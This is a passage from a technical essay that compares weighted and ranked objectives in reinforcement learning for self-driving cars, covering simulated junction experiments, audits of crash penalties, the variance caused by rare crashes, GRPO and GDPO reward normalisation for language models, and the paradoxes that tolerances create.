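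D(a) = (1/N) × the sum over k of |zₖ* − zₖ(a)|

Action a beats action b if D(b) − D(a) is greater than the tolerance, ε.

The reference is never below the action at any level, because it is the maximum, so the absolute value signs make no difference. The average of the differences is therefore the difference of the averages:

D(a) = average of z* − average of z(a)

Subtracting one action's distance from another's cancels the reference:

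D(b) − D(a) = average of z(a) − average of z(b)

Action a therefore ranks above action b exactly when its normalised average exceeds b's by more than the tolerance. The agent would rank the actions the same way if it averaged each action's quantiles and ignored the reference profile.

Suppose one action returns −10 or 0 with equal probability and another always returns −5. With two quantiles, their profiles are (−10, 0) and (−5, −5), and the reference is (−5, 0). The first action is 5 below the reference at the lower quantile, and the second is 5 below it at the upper quantile. Both distances are 2.5, so the actions tie, although only the first can return −10.

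The derivation assumes that, for each objective, the agent normalises every quantile of every action by subtracting the same number and dividing by the same scale. If it normalised each quantile level separately, the rule would no longer reduce to a comparison of averages, but it would not necessarily be more cautious. Suppose the agent scores the worse action 0 and the better action 1 at each level. The profiles (−10, 0) and (−5, −5), which have equal averages, still tie because each is better at one level. But (−100, 0) and (−5, −5) also tie, although their averages are −50 and −5. Separate normalisation shrinks large differences, such as the one between a crash and a safe drive.

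With a shared normalisation, a total order and the same tolerances, Pr-IQN therefore selects actions the same way as lexicographic Q-learning. Pr-IQN adds a neural network that learns quantiles, a normalised scale for the tolerance, and a way to handle unranked objectives.

Other comparisons respond to the shape of a distribution. Squaring the shortfalls before averaging them, for example, makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. With four quantiles, (−20, 0, 0, 0) and (−5, −5, −5, −5) have the same average, so they tie under Quantile Dominance. Compared quantile by quantile, the first falls short of the second by 15 once, and the second falls short of the first by 5 three times. The average squared shortfalls are 56.25 and 18.75, so an agent using squares would choose the steady return.

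Stochastic dominance, a standard way to compare gambles, is another option. One action first-order dominates another if it is at least as good at every quantile and better at one. Neither (−10, 0) nor (−5, −5) dominates the other in this sense, so they remain unranked. Second-order dominance also favours less spread when the averages are equal, so it prefers (−5, −5). In *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues (2026) use such tests to improve policies with several objectives, measuring the largest gap by which a new policy's distribution fails to dominate the current one's.

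### How much risk the tolerance lets through

The effect of the tolerance depends on the normalisation scale. At the junction, going averages −10 on safety and waiting averages 0. Suppose the scale is 1,000 points, the difference between a crash and no crash. The normalised gap is then 0.01, which is also the crash risk. With a tolerance of 0.2, the car would treat the two actions as tied on safety. It would then compare them on speed and go, because going scores clearly higher.

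On that scale, the car would ignore any difference in crash risk of up to 20 percentage points, so strictly ranking safety first can still permit a lot of risk. To make the car wait at a 1% risk, the designer would need a tolerance below 0.01 or a scale below 50 points.

A tolerance can also produce preferences that go round in a circle. Bring back the option of edging forward, which averages −5 on safety and −11 on speed, and set the tolerance to 0.006, which is 6 points of safety on the same scale:

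- Edging forward ties with waiting on safety and beats it on speed.
- Going ties with edging forward on safety and beats it on speed.
- Waiting beats going on safety, because the gap is 10 points.

Each action loses to one of the others. Pr-IQN still reaches a decision because it removes actions one objective at a time. It first eliminates going, which loses to waiting on safety, and then eliminates waiting, which loses to edging forward on speed. But if a vehicle behind made waiting impossible, only edging forward and going would be left. They would tie on safety, and the car would go. Removing waiting, which the car wasn't going to choose, would therefore change its choice from edging forward to going, which is more dangerous.

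Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks avoid these circles by applying a threshold to each option's own risk instead of to the difference between two options:

violation = risk − threshold, or 0 if that is negative

For each rule, the designer chooses a threshold and a risk measure, such as the average violation, the worst case or CVaR. Wongpiromsarn proves that if the measure never rates a larger cost as less risky, the resulting preferences form a preorder, which means they can't contain a cycle of strict preferences.

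With a threshold of 0.5% at the junction, going has a violation of half a percentage point and waiting has none, so the car waits. With a threshold of 1%, neither has a violation, so the car goes because it is quicker. The threshold works like a safety limit, and an option gets no credit for being safer than it requires. But a limit alone would not rank options that all exceed it, whereas this method ranks the one with the smallest violation highest.

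This also provides a way to compare actions whose outcomes are uncertain, which the original rulebooks lacked. The car's path can affect the probabilities, as when slowing down near a crosswalk makes a pedestrian more likely to step out. Wongpiromsarn's method evaluates candidate paths before the car follows one, so it still needs a separate system to propose the paths and a model of how other road users will respond.

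### Tests at simulated junctions

Abouelazm and colleagues tested Pr-IQN in CARLA, a driving simulator, at junctions without traffic lights or signs showing who goes first. The agents trained at several T-junctions and four-way junctions with random vehicles and obstacles. The researchers then tested them at one T-junction and two four-way junctions they had not seen in training. Traffic density was 50%, 75% or 100% of the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles.

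The comparison included three other agents:

- IQN learned one return distribution from a weighted sum of the objectives.
- Ensemble IQN learned from the same sum but had as many output heads as Pr-IQN, to test whether a larger network could explain any gain.
- MA-IQN had a separate head for each objective, like Pr-IQN, but chose the action with the highest average across all the objectives.

For the weighted sum, the researchers used a scheme from the earlier paper *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies the weight by a fixed fraction at each level down the hierarchy. *Balancing Progress and Safety* used a quarter, so progress had a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. A collision replaced the reward for that step with a penalty of 25 to 50 points, depending on the car's speed.

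The researchers trained each agent with three random seeds, which vary the random parts of training, and tested each trained policy three times. The table gives the average percentage of drives that reached the goal and the percentage that ended in a collision. The Pr-IQN results are for the researchers' preferred version, which uses a total order, a tolerance of 0.2 and the altered training target.

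| Agent | Success, 50% density | Success, 75% | Success, 100% | Collisions, 50% density | Collisions, 75% | Collisions, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN | 73.7 | 51.3 | 43.4 | 24.8 | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Ensemble IQN | 70.4 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
| MA-IQN | 59.4 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| Pr-IQN | 81.6 | 67.9 | 63.7 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

Pr-IQN did best at every density, and its advantage over IQN grew as traffic became heavier. At full density it succeeded on 63.7% of drives, compared with 43.4% for IQN. It also improved the average rewards for safety, risk and lane keeping at all three densities.

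However, there were only three training runs, and the baselines varied a lot between them. At full density, IQN's success rate had a standard deviation of 17.7 percentage points, almost as large as the 20.3 points by which it trailed Pr-IQN. Pr-IQN's standard deviation was 4.3 points. The evidence that Pr-IQN is better is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much better it is. Its consistency may also be useful, since a designer who trains an agent only once wants to know what to expect.

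Pr-IQN, the best agent, still crashed on more than a third of its drives at full density, although its hierarchy ranked safety first. It almost never ran out of time, since 99.7% of drives ended in success, a collision or leaving the road. An agent that put safety strictly first would run out of time before taking a risk it could foresee. The crashes must therefore have come from dangers that the agent failed to foresee or could not avoid, or from risks that the tolerance allowed.

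### What produced the gain

The results support ranking over the specific weighted sum that was tested. Extra network capacity doesn't explain the gain, because Pr-IQN's success rate at full density was 13.9 points higher than the ensemble's. Separate heads don't explain it either, since MA-IQN had them and did worst. But MA-IQN gave every objective equal influence on its choice of action, so comfort counted as much as safety. A closer test of ranking would have kept the separate heads and combined their values using the baseline's weights.

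The researchers also tried several versions of Pr-IQN on the test junctions but used only one weighting scheme for the baselines. Better weights might have closed some of the gap, so the experiment shows only that ranking beat this particular weighted sum.

The role of the distributions is harder to establish because every agent in the comparison, including the baselines, learned them. To isolate their effect, the researchers would have needed to test a version of Pr-IQN whose heads learned only averages, with everything else unchanged.

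They did test other ways of comparing actions. The versions below all had a total order, a tolerance of 0.4 and the altered training target:

| Comparison | Success, 50% density | Success, 75% | Success, 100% | Collisions, 100% density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 63.5 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 61.6 |
| CVaR | 51.8 | 27.5 | 22.4 | 73.8 |
| Quantile Dominance | 76.3 | 58.0 | 45.5 | 51.2 |

Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that averages and CVaR do worse because these measures discard the structure of the distribution. But if Quantile Dominance uses a shared normalisation, it discards the same structure, so this can't explain its advantage over averages. A difference in scale is a more likely explanation, because a tolerance of 0.4 can remove very different sets of actions depending on whether the returns are normalised.

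Judging by the reported rewards, this effect could be large. At full density, IQN crashed or left the road on 56.4% of drives, yet its average safety reward was −0.017 per drive, or about −0.03 per failed drive. If the safety head learned returns on this scale and the agent compared raw averages, even an action certain to cause a crash would fall within a tolerance of 0.4, so the safety filter would never remove anything. If the agent instead normalised the averages as it does the quantiles, the two rules would be identical, and the difference in results would have to come from chance in training and testing.

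Tightening the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2, which made the agent apply the ranking to smaller differences, raised Pr-IQN's success rate at full density from 45.5% to 63.7% and cut collisions from 51.2% to 35.3%. Ranking objectives helped little in heavy traffic at the looser setting, where Pr-IQN was only 2.1 points ahead of IQN on success and was behind the ensemble.

An earlier result gives no sign that learning distributions made the car more successful. In 2025, Abouelazm and colleagues trained a DQN, which learns only averages, using the same kinds of sensors and planner and a similar set of junctions. At full density, the DQN succeeded on 48.4% of drives, crashed on 38.8% and left the road on 12.8%. In the later tests, IQN succeeded on 43.4%, crashed on 53.8% and left the road on 2.6%. The comparison is loose because the reward hierarchies were not identical. Distributions could still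 have helped Pr-IQN indirectly, by giving the shared part of the network more to learn from.

Enforcing the ranking during training had mixed effects. These are the results for Pr-IQN with a total order and a tolerance of 0.2:

| Measure | Ranking in training? | 50% density | 75% density | 100% density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No | 81.6 | 64.6 | 61.2 |
| Success | Yes | 81.6 | 67.9 | 63.7 |
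| Collisions | No | 13.6 | 27.7 | 33.5 |
| Collisions | Yes | 17.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Off the road | No | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Off the road | Yes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With the ranking in training, success rose at the two higher densities, but collisions rose slightly at all three. Fewer cars left the road, though the drop was too small to offset the extra collisions. The additional successes came from drives that had previously ended without success, a collision or leaving the road, presumably because time ran out. Such drives made up 2.6%, 4.5% and 4.0% of the total at the three densities without the ranking, and almost disappeared once it was added.

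One possible reason is that a progress head that doesn't account for the safety filter predicts progress that the filter will later block, so the car gets stuck. Correcting the progress head gets the car moving again, and some of those drives then end in crashes. Collisions rose by only 1.8 to 3.9 points, which could be due to chance with three seeds. If the increases are real, though, a designer who puts safety first should prefer the version trained without the ranking, even though the researchers prefer the other one for its higher success rate.

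Using the ranking in training made a much clearer difference when risk and lane keeping were unranked. At full density, it raised success from 50.3% to 64.2% and reduced collisions from 45.3% to 34.3%. These results are about as good as the total order's, so the designer didn't have to rank every pair of objectives to get the benefit. The altered training target can therefore reduce crashes, even though it doesn't directly change what the safety head learns.

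Two months later, some of the same researchers published an agent that uses return distributions more directly but does not rank objectives. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained an IQN on a single reward at junctions in CARLA. The agent chooses actions by CVaR.

During training, the agent can also request actions from an expert driving program. It has several output heads that learn from different parts of its experience, and it requests help when their outputs differ, which suggests the situation is unfamiliar. It also requests help when the worst returns of its chosen action vary widely, which suggests the action is dangerous even if the situation is familiar. In both cases, it compares the current uncertainty with recent levels instead of using a fixed threshold.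 It follows the expert for a short stretch and then has to wait before requesting help again, so that it doesn't come to depend on the expert.

This agent's success rate was 5–7% higher than that of an ordinary IQN. The lower tail of the return distribution affected both its choice of action and its requests for help, and an average would not have provided that information. But the agent also learned from the expert's driving, which could account for much of the improvement.

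## Do large weights protect safety in practice?

For any fixed list of junctions, some finite crash penalty is large enough for a weighted sum to rank safety first. A designer still has to find that penalty, and an agent has to learn from it. Most published driving rewards that researchers have checked set the penalty far too low. A penalty high enough to prevent rare crashes makes returns vary so much that the agent needs an enormous number of trials.

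### An audit of published rewards

In 2021, Knox and colleagues audited the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from self-driving venues. They studied ten of the papers closely. Only one fully described its learning problem, so they wrote to the researchers for missing details. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten, which left nine rewards to test.

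The test compares a car that reaches its destination, one that drives well until it crashes halfway, and one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rank the successful drive first and the crash last, but seven of the nine rewards scored the crash above staying parked.

The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives one point for each metre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculate that a crash that does the maximum damage subtracts 0.00002 points for the damage and 2 points for leaving the lane. On a one-kilometre route, finishing scores 1,003, crashing halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. An agent trained on this reward has no reason to seek a crash, but it would set off even if it were certain to crash halfway.

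The other two rewards put the three drives in the right order, so Knox and colleagues measured how much risk they tolerate. They used the continuity axiom, looking for the chance of success p at which driving and parking are equally good:

return of parking = p × return of success + (1 − p) × return of crash

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing junctions with an obstructed view. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. A four-second crossing therefore scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and sitting still until the 20-second limit scores −1. This gives

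p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Driving scores higher than parking unless more than 16.5% of attempts end in a crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that crashes every 0.11 kilometres can still score higher than one that stays parked.

LeTS-Drive has the strictest of the nine rewards, with a collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. At the car's average speed, the penalty is about 2,300 points. A car that sits still for the full two minutes loses 120 points, so a car that crashes once per kilometre still scores higher than one that never moves. Knox and colleagues estimate that this crash rate is 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The collision penalty in Isele and colleagues' reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to hold a car to even that teenager's standard.

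These figures depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, and one of the seven failing rewards was for a racing game. They also describe the rewards rather than the behavior of trained cars, which may crash less often than their rewards allow. Still, no plausible change to the assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

The way designers choose weights helps explain the gap. Researchers from eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A weight chosen this way depends on what a particular algorithm could learn in a particular test, so it may not correspond to any level of risk the designer would accept.

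### Later rewards

Abouelazm and colleagues found the same difficulty in their 2024 review of driving rewards. They write that a collision penalty set by hand is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of every other term. Designers have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the terms, and the best weights may differ between manoeuvres. Some researchers infer weights from recordings of expert drivers, but this takes a lot of computing power and varied data. Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic way to check a reward, only the manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed. They also note that lexicographic methods need a hand-tuned threshold for each objective, so switching to ranking does not eliminate tuning.

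In a newer survey, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) cover about 100 papers that use CARLA. They list safety guarantees and sparse rewards, which give the agent feedback only occasionally, among the field's persistent problems.

Small penalties still appear in recent work. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a reward for junctions that gives 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If parking scores 0 and only these terms count, driving has the higher expected reward until the risk of a crash exceeds 67% under the junction reward, or the risk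 of hitting a pedestrian exceeds 62.5% under the urban one. Both rewards also have smaller terms at each step, which would shift these figures.

*Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a larger collision penalty, about −3,000. At the junction, a penalty of that size would still let the car accept a 0.33% risk of a crash to save ten seconds.

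*CaRL* (2025) gives a different reason to distrust summed rewards. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed to optimise a popular summed driving reward when each update used a larger batch of data. The paper replaces the sum with the share of the route completed. An infraction either ends the drive or multiplies the reward by a factor below one. After 300 million samples in CARLA, the resulting agent beat other reinforcement-learning agents with more complicated rewards by a large margin. But if a crash only forfeits the rest of the route, crashing halfway still scores higher than staying parked, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' simplest test despite the agent's strong benchmark results.

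### Why not just raise the penalty?

An agent crashes often early in training, so a severe penalty may teach it not to drive at all. Suppose a new agent at the junction crashes on 20% of its attempts and the penalty is 1,005. Going averages −205 and waiting gently averages −15. The agent correctly learns to wait, so it never gets the practice that would have lowered its crash rate.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Raising the weight resembles the rising fine in a constrained MDP, except that the designer fixes the final weight in advance, based on an acceptable level of risk. They leave it to later research to show that agents can learn from a reward that passes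 their tests.

### What a large penalty does to learning

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that raising the penalty creates a statistical problem. Suppose an accident scores −r and every other drive scores between −1 and 1. If the probability of an accident is p, then r must be much larger than 1/p, so the penalty has to grow as accidents become rarer, as in the junction example.

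But the variance of the return (its spread around the average) is then about pr², which is larger than r. To keep accidents below one in a billion, the designer needs a penalty well above a billion, and the variance is even higher.

At the junction, the break-even penalty is 5 + 10/p, so a crash scores 10/p points less than a safe crossing. The variance of the return from going is

p(1 − p) × (10/p)² ≈ 100/p

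Averaging n independent trials divides the variance by n. For the average to have a typical error of one point, or one second, the car therefore needs about 100/p trials:

| Crash risk of going | Break-even penalty | Typical spread of a single return | Trials needed | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,005 | 99 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 10,005 | 316 | 99,900 | 100 |
| One in a million | 10,000,005 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 |

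The car has to crash about a hundred times in every case, and an error of one second may still be too large. With the original penalty of 1,000, going scores only 0.05 points higher than waiting, and reducing the typical error to 0.05 points would take about 3.9 million trials.

The usual way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, before each update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline is just as hard to estimate when rare accidents dominate it. They add that if an accident has probability p per drive, an agent needs about 1/p drives on average to encounter one. The 300 million samples in *CaRL* would make up six million junction crossings if every sample were a step in a crossing and each crossing took 50 steps. At a crash risk of one in a million per crossing, the agent would encounter about six crashes.

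Ranking the objectives doesn't remove this difficulty, because an agent with a separate crash signal still needs about 100 million trials to estimate a one-in-a-million risk to within 10%. Multiplying the signal by ten million scales the noise and the information equally. The variance argument therefore counts mainly against learning about safety from rare crashes, whichever rule the agent uses to combine its objectives.

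Separate scores do keep a large crash penalty from obscuring what the agent learns about speed and comfort. Suppose the car can cross smoothly or with a jolt that loses it 2 points, and the crash risk is one in a million either way. If the car learns only from a combined return, with a crash penalty of ten million points, it needs about 200 million crossings of each kind to measure the difference to within a point. With a separate comfort score, it needs only one of each, as long as the jolt always loses it the same number of points. A ranking agent can use this information if its tolerance is wide enough to treat the two crossings as equally safe.

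### Removing crashes from the reward, or finding more of them

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose taking safety out of the learned part of the system. Their agent learns what they call desires: a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it. A conventional planner then looks for a path that satisfies them without breaking fixed safety rules. One rule forbids the car from coming close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time.

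This design was demonstrated on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and some have to cross to the other side. The test relied on proprietary software and isn't presented as a reproducible experiment. The planner's safety also depends on its predictions of what other drivers will do.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that assumptions of this kind are hard to design and verify for every traffic situation. They prefer to train on the rare events. Most driving contains almost no information about how to avoid a crash, so including it in an update adds noise. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if a share ρ (rho) of the data is safety-critical, using only that share reduces the variance of the update by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one event in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

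Deciding which events are critical is difficult. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the agent also has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing. A drive that ends in a crash may also include long stretches unrelated to the crash. If designers can identify the critical events, they can use a much larger penalty without needing hundreds of millions of trials, and the variance objection to weighted sums becomes much weaker.

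### How summed rewards lose information

Researchers who train language models have tested reward weights more directly. They often want a model's answers to be both correct and short, with correctness taking priority. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model is trained on the sum of two such rewards using GRPO, a common training method.

GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

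Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the larger spread cancels the larger gain. Training therefore reinforces an answer that satisfies both aims no more strongly than an answer that satisfies one.

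GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately before adding the results. This raises the advantage of the answer that earns both rewards from 0.71 to 1.41. Liu and colleagues also say that separate normalisation helps when every answer has the same total but from different rewards. In their example, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The separate advantages are nonzero, but they cancel exactly when GDPO adds them with equal weights.

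Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the criticism to continuous rewards. They prove that GRPO can't distinguish two answers with the same total, however different their individual scores. A defender of weighted sums could reply that two such answers are equally good if the weights are right. The loss caused by dividing by the spread is harder to defend, because it affects answers whose totals differ.

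Normalizing rewards within a group can also make the size of a crash penalty irrelevant. Suppose the junction car is trained with GRPO in groups of 16 attempts, and in each group it goes eight times and waits gently eight times. In a group without a crash, each attempt to go has an advantage of about 0.97 and each wait has about −0.97. If one attempt ends in a crash and the penalty is very large, that attempt has an advantage of about −3.75 and the other 15 have about 0.25 each. These advantages are almost the same whether the penalty is a million or a billion.

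If the risk of a crash were one in a million, about one group in 125,000 would contain a crash. All the others would train the car to go, and no crash penalty could offset them. GDPO lets the designer apply a weight after normalising the crash score, but it then normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch, which again limits the influence of a single crash.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, describes the general problem as one reward's scale dominating the shared measure of spread. It also describes an opposite failure, which occurs when one reward tends to rise as another falls. Their sum then barely varies, and dividing by its small spread turns noise into large advantages.

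Leaving out the division didn't work in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a small model to call software tools correctly and in the required format. GRPO without the division never produced the right format, while standard GRPO produced it 76% of the time and GDPO 81%, averaged over five runs.

### Halving a weight, with little effect

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with seven billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-7B, to solve math problems. It earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. To give correctness priority, they reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

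Any length weight between 0 and 1 ranks individual answers in the intended order. At 0.5, a short correct answer scores 1.5, a long correct answer 1, a short wrong answer 0.5 and a long wrong answer 0. But the weights made little difference to what the model learned. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by no more than 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 points under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

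Liu and colleagues say this happens because brevity is much easier to learn than correctness. In training runs on a smaller model, the length score was almost perfect within about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. The beginner at the junction has a similar problem, because staying still is a much easier way to avoid crashes than learning to cross safely.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

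Liu and colleagues then changed the reward so that a short answer earned the length point only if it was also correct. A short wrong answer now scored nothing. These are the results on AIME, with both rewards at a weight of 1:

| Training method | When a short answer earns the length point | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Always | 50.2% | 2.1% |
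| GDPO | Always | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the condition raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, putting it above the original model's, and most answers stayed within the limit. On four other sets of problems, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.9.

Liu and colleagues say that the condition forces the model to maximise the higher-priority reward first. That is true of a single answer, because any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. It isn't true of a model's average over many answers, which is

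average reward = share correct × (1 + share of correct answers that are short)

A model that is correct 60% of the time and always short averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while one that is correct 90% of the time and never short averages 0.9. Maximising the average would therefore sacrifice 30 percentage points of accuracy for brevity. The more accurate model scores higher only if the length weight is below 0.5, so the designer still has to choose a weight.

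At the junction, too, counting speed only on safe drives doesn't change how much risk the car accepts to save time. Suppose the car earns a bonus for every safe crossing, loses points for delay only when it crosses safely, and scores zero for a crash. At a 1% risk of a crash, it waits only if the bonus exceeds 1,005, which is exactly the threshold for an ordinary crash penalty.

The condition did make the weights more useful. With it in place, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a designer would expect.

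Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, avoid weights by ranking the answers before training on them. They rank correct answers above wrong ones, then shorter answers above longer ones, treating lengths within the same band as equal. A separate model's judgement of quality settles any remaining ties. One version of the method converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. Their methods used fewer tokens than the rivals they tested while keeping accuracy high.

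But the model still maximises an average. If its answers rank first 60% of the time and last 40%, its average score is 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would get by always ranking in the middle. When the lowest-ranked answers are wrong and the middle ones are correct but long, the model again gives up correctness for brevity.

GDPO also applies each reward's advantage to every token in an answer, although a reward may depend on only a few of them. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead have the model reprocess its answer with and without the information used to check it for a given reward. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most receive more of that reward's advantage. Their models learned faster and performed better on database queries, tool calls and instructions with several requirements. A driving agent has a similar problem when it has to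 work out which of hundreds of earlier actions caused a crash.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

In existing driving comparisons, the weighted and ranked methods also differ in other ways. Pr-IQN was compared with only one weighting scheme, and LexiSafe had adjustable penalties that the weighted methods tested against it lacked.

A fairer experiment would give every agent the same training data and the same network, with a separate output for each objective. The agents would differ only in how they combined those outputs. Some would use fixed weights, some would raise the crash weight gradually as Knox and colleagues propose, and some would rank the objectives. The researchers would make as many attempts to tune the weights as to tune the tolerances, and train each agent many times with different random seeds.

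The simulated junctions would have known crash risks, from 1% down to one in a million, so that the researchers could calculate the best policy for each reward. The test junctions would include longer waits and smaller risks than any in training. To measure rare crashes without running billions of drives, the researchers could make the simulator produce dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic, then adjust the crash rate to account for the difference.

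The researchers would also report the return of every agent trained on a weighted sum, measured by the reward it was trained on. Knox and colleagues found that only three of the eight papers they checked for this had reported it, which made it hard to tell bad rewards from bad learning. When a car goes but should wait, the penalty is too small if going has a higher true average return than waiting. If going has a lower return, the penalty was large enough and the agent failed to learn from it.

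The results would support weights if a penalty chosen on the training junctions also kept the car safe at the new ones without making it freeze. They would support ranking if the weighted agents crashed more often than the ranked ones at the same average speed. If both kinds of agent did well when the risk was 1% but badly when it was one in a million, designers would gain more from finding better examples of danger than from changing how the agent combines its objectives.

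## Should safety ever be traded for speed or comfort?

The paralysis objection is that a car that followed a strict ranking perfectly might never leave its parking space. Driving off carries some risk of a crash, perhaps one in a billion at the first junction. If staying parked is less risky, the car stays parked, even if the passenger needs to get to hospital. The Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues leads to the same result, because it ranks any chance of a crash below every safe option.

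The objection also applies to a car that is already on the road. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that strict priority may lead an agent to stand still, giving up significant progress for a negligible gain in clearance. The car would compare two actions on speed or comfort only if their estimated risks were exactly equal, which almost never happens.

Under strict ranking, the agent chooses the option with the lowest risk, even if that risk isn't zero. A car stalled in the fast lane of a motorway would usually be safer moving, so it would move if it could. If the passenger would otherwise cycle to work, driving may be safer than staying parked, but the car will take this into account only if its designer counts the risks people face when they don't use it.

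An infinite crash penalty would be worse. It would give every action with any crash risk the same expected return, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. One drug has a 20% chance of causing a fatal reaction and another has a 1% chance. If a death counts as infinitely bad, the two drugs are equally bad. A strict ranking keeps a separate score for deaths, which makes the safer drug the better choice. But because driving carries some risk of death, a strict ranking still forbids a short drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills, a trip many people would make without hesitation.

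### Treating small differences as ties

Designers who favour ranking usually reply that the car would move if the ranking had a tolerance, so that it ignored small differences in risk. With a tolerance of one in a million, driving off and staying parked count as equally safe, and the car drives off because that is quicker.

Ties within a safety tolerance aren't transitive. Suppose three actions have safety scores of 0, 0.15 and 0.30, where higher is safer, and the tolerance is 0.2. The action scoring 0.15 ties with each of the other two, but the action scoring 0.30 beats the one scoring 0. Adding a tolerance therefore gives up transitivity as well as continuity, the only axiom that strict ranking gave up.

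If the less safe actions are quicker, the preferences can form a cycle, as they did when the car could edge forward. Safety can also decline step by step. A manufacturer might install new driving software whenever it is quicker than the current version and ties with it on safety. An update that lowers the safety score from 0.30 to 0.15 would pass this test, and so would the next one, from 0.15 to 0, even though the manufacturer would have rejected a single update from 0.30 to 0.

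Sorting the scores into fixed bands, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, makes ties transitive again. But scores of 0.19 and 0.21 then fall in different bands, so the car could never choose 0.19 over 0.21, however much time it saved. Within the lower band, it would accept a drop in score from 0.19 to 0 to save a second.

The other problem is that small risks add up. Suppose a trip involves 1,000 decisions, and at each one the car takes an extra risk of one in a million because the tolerance allows it:

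risk per trip = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

That is about one crash per thousand trips. Someone making two such trips a day would have a 52% chance of a crash within a year.

Risks also accumulate under a weighted sum, but the car takes each one only if it gains enough in return. With a crash penalty of about ten million points, it accepts a one-in-a-million risk of crashing only if doing so saves about ten seconds, so taking 1,000 of these risks would save nearly three hours. A car with a tolerance would take the same 1,000 risks to save a tenth of a second each, or less than two minutes in total.

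The effect of a tolerance also depends on how often the car makes decisions. Suppose driving in the oncoming lane for five seconds carries a 1% risk of a crash, spread evenly over that time. Each extra second there adds 0.2%, and each extra tenth of a second adds 0.02%. If the tolerance is 0.1%, a car that decides once a second will return to its own lane as soon as it can. A car that decides ten times a second will treat staying and returning as equally safe at each decision, so it will stay in the oncoming lane as long as that lane is quicker.

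### The same dispute in moral philosophy

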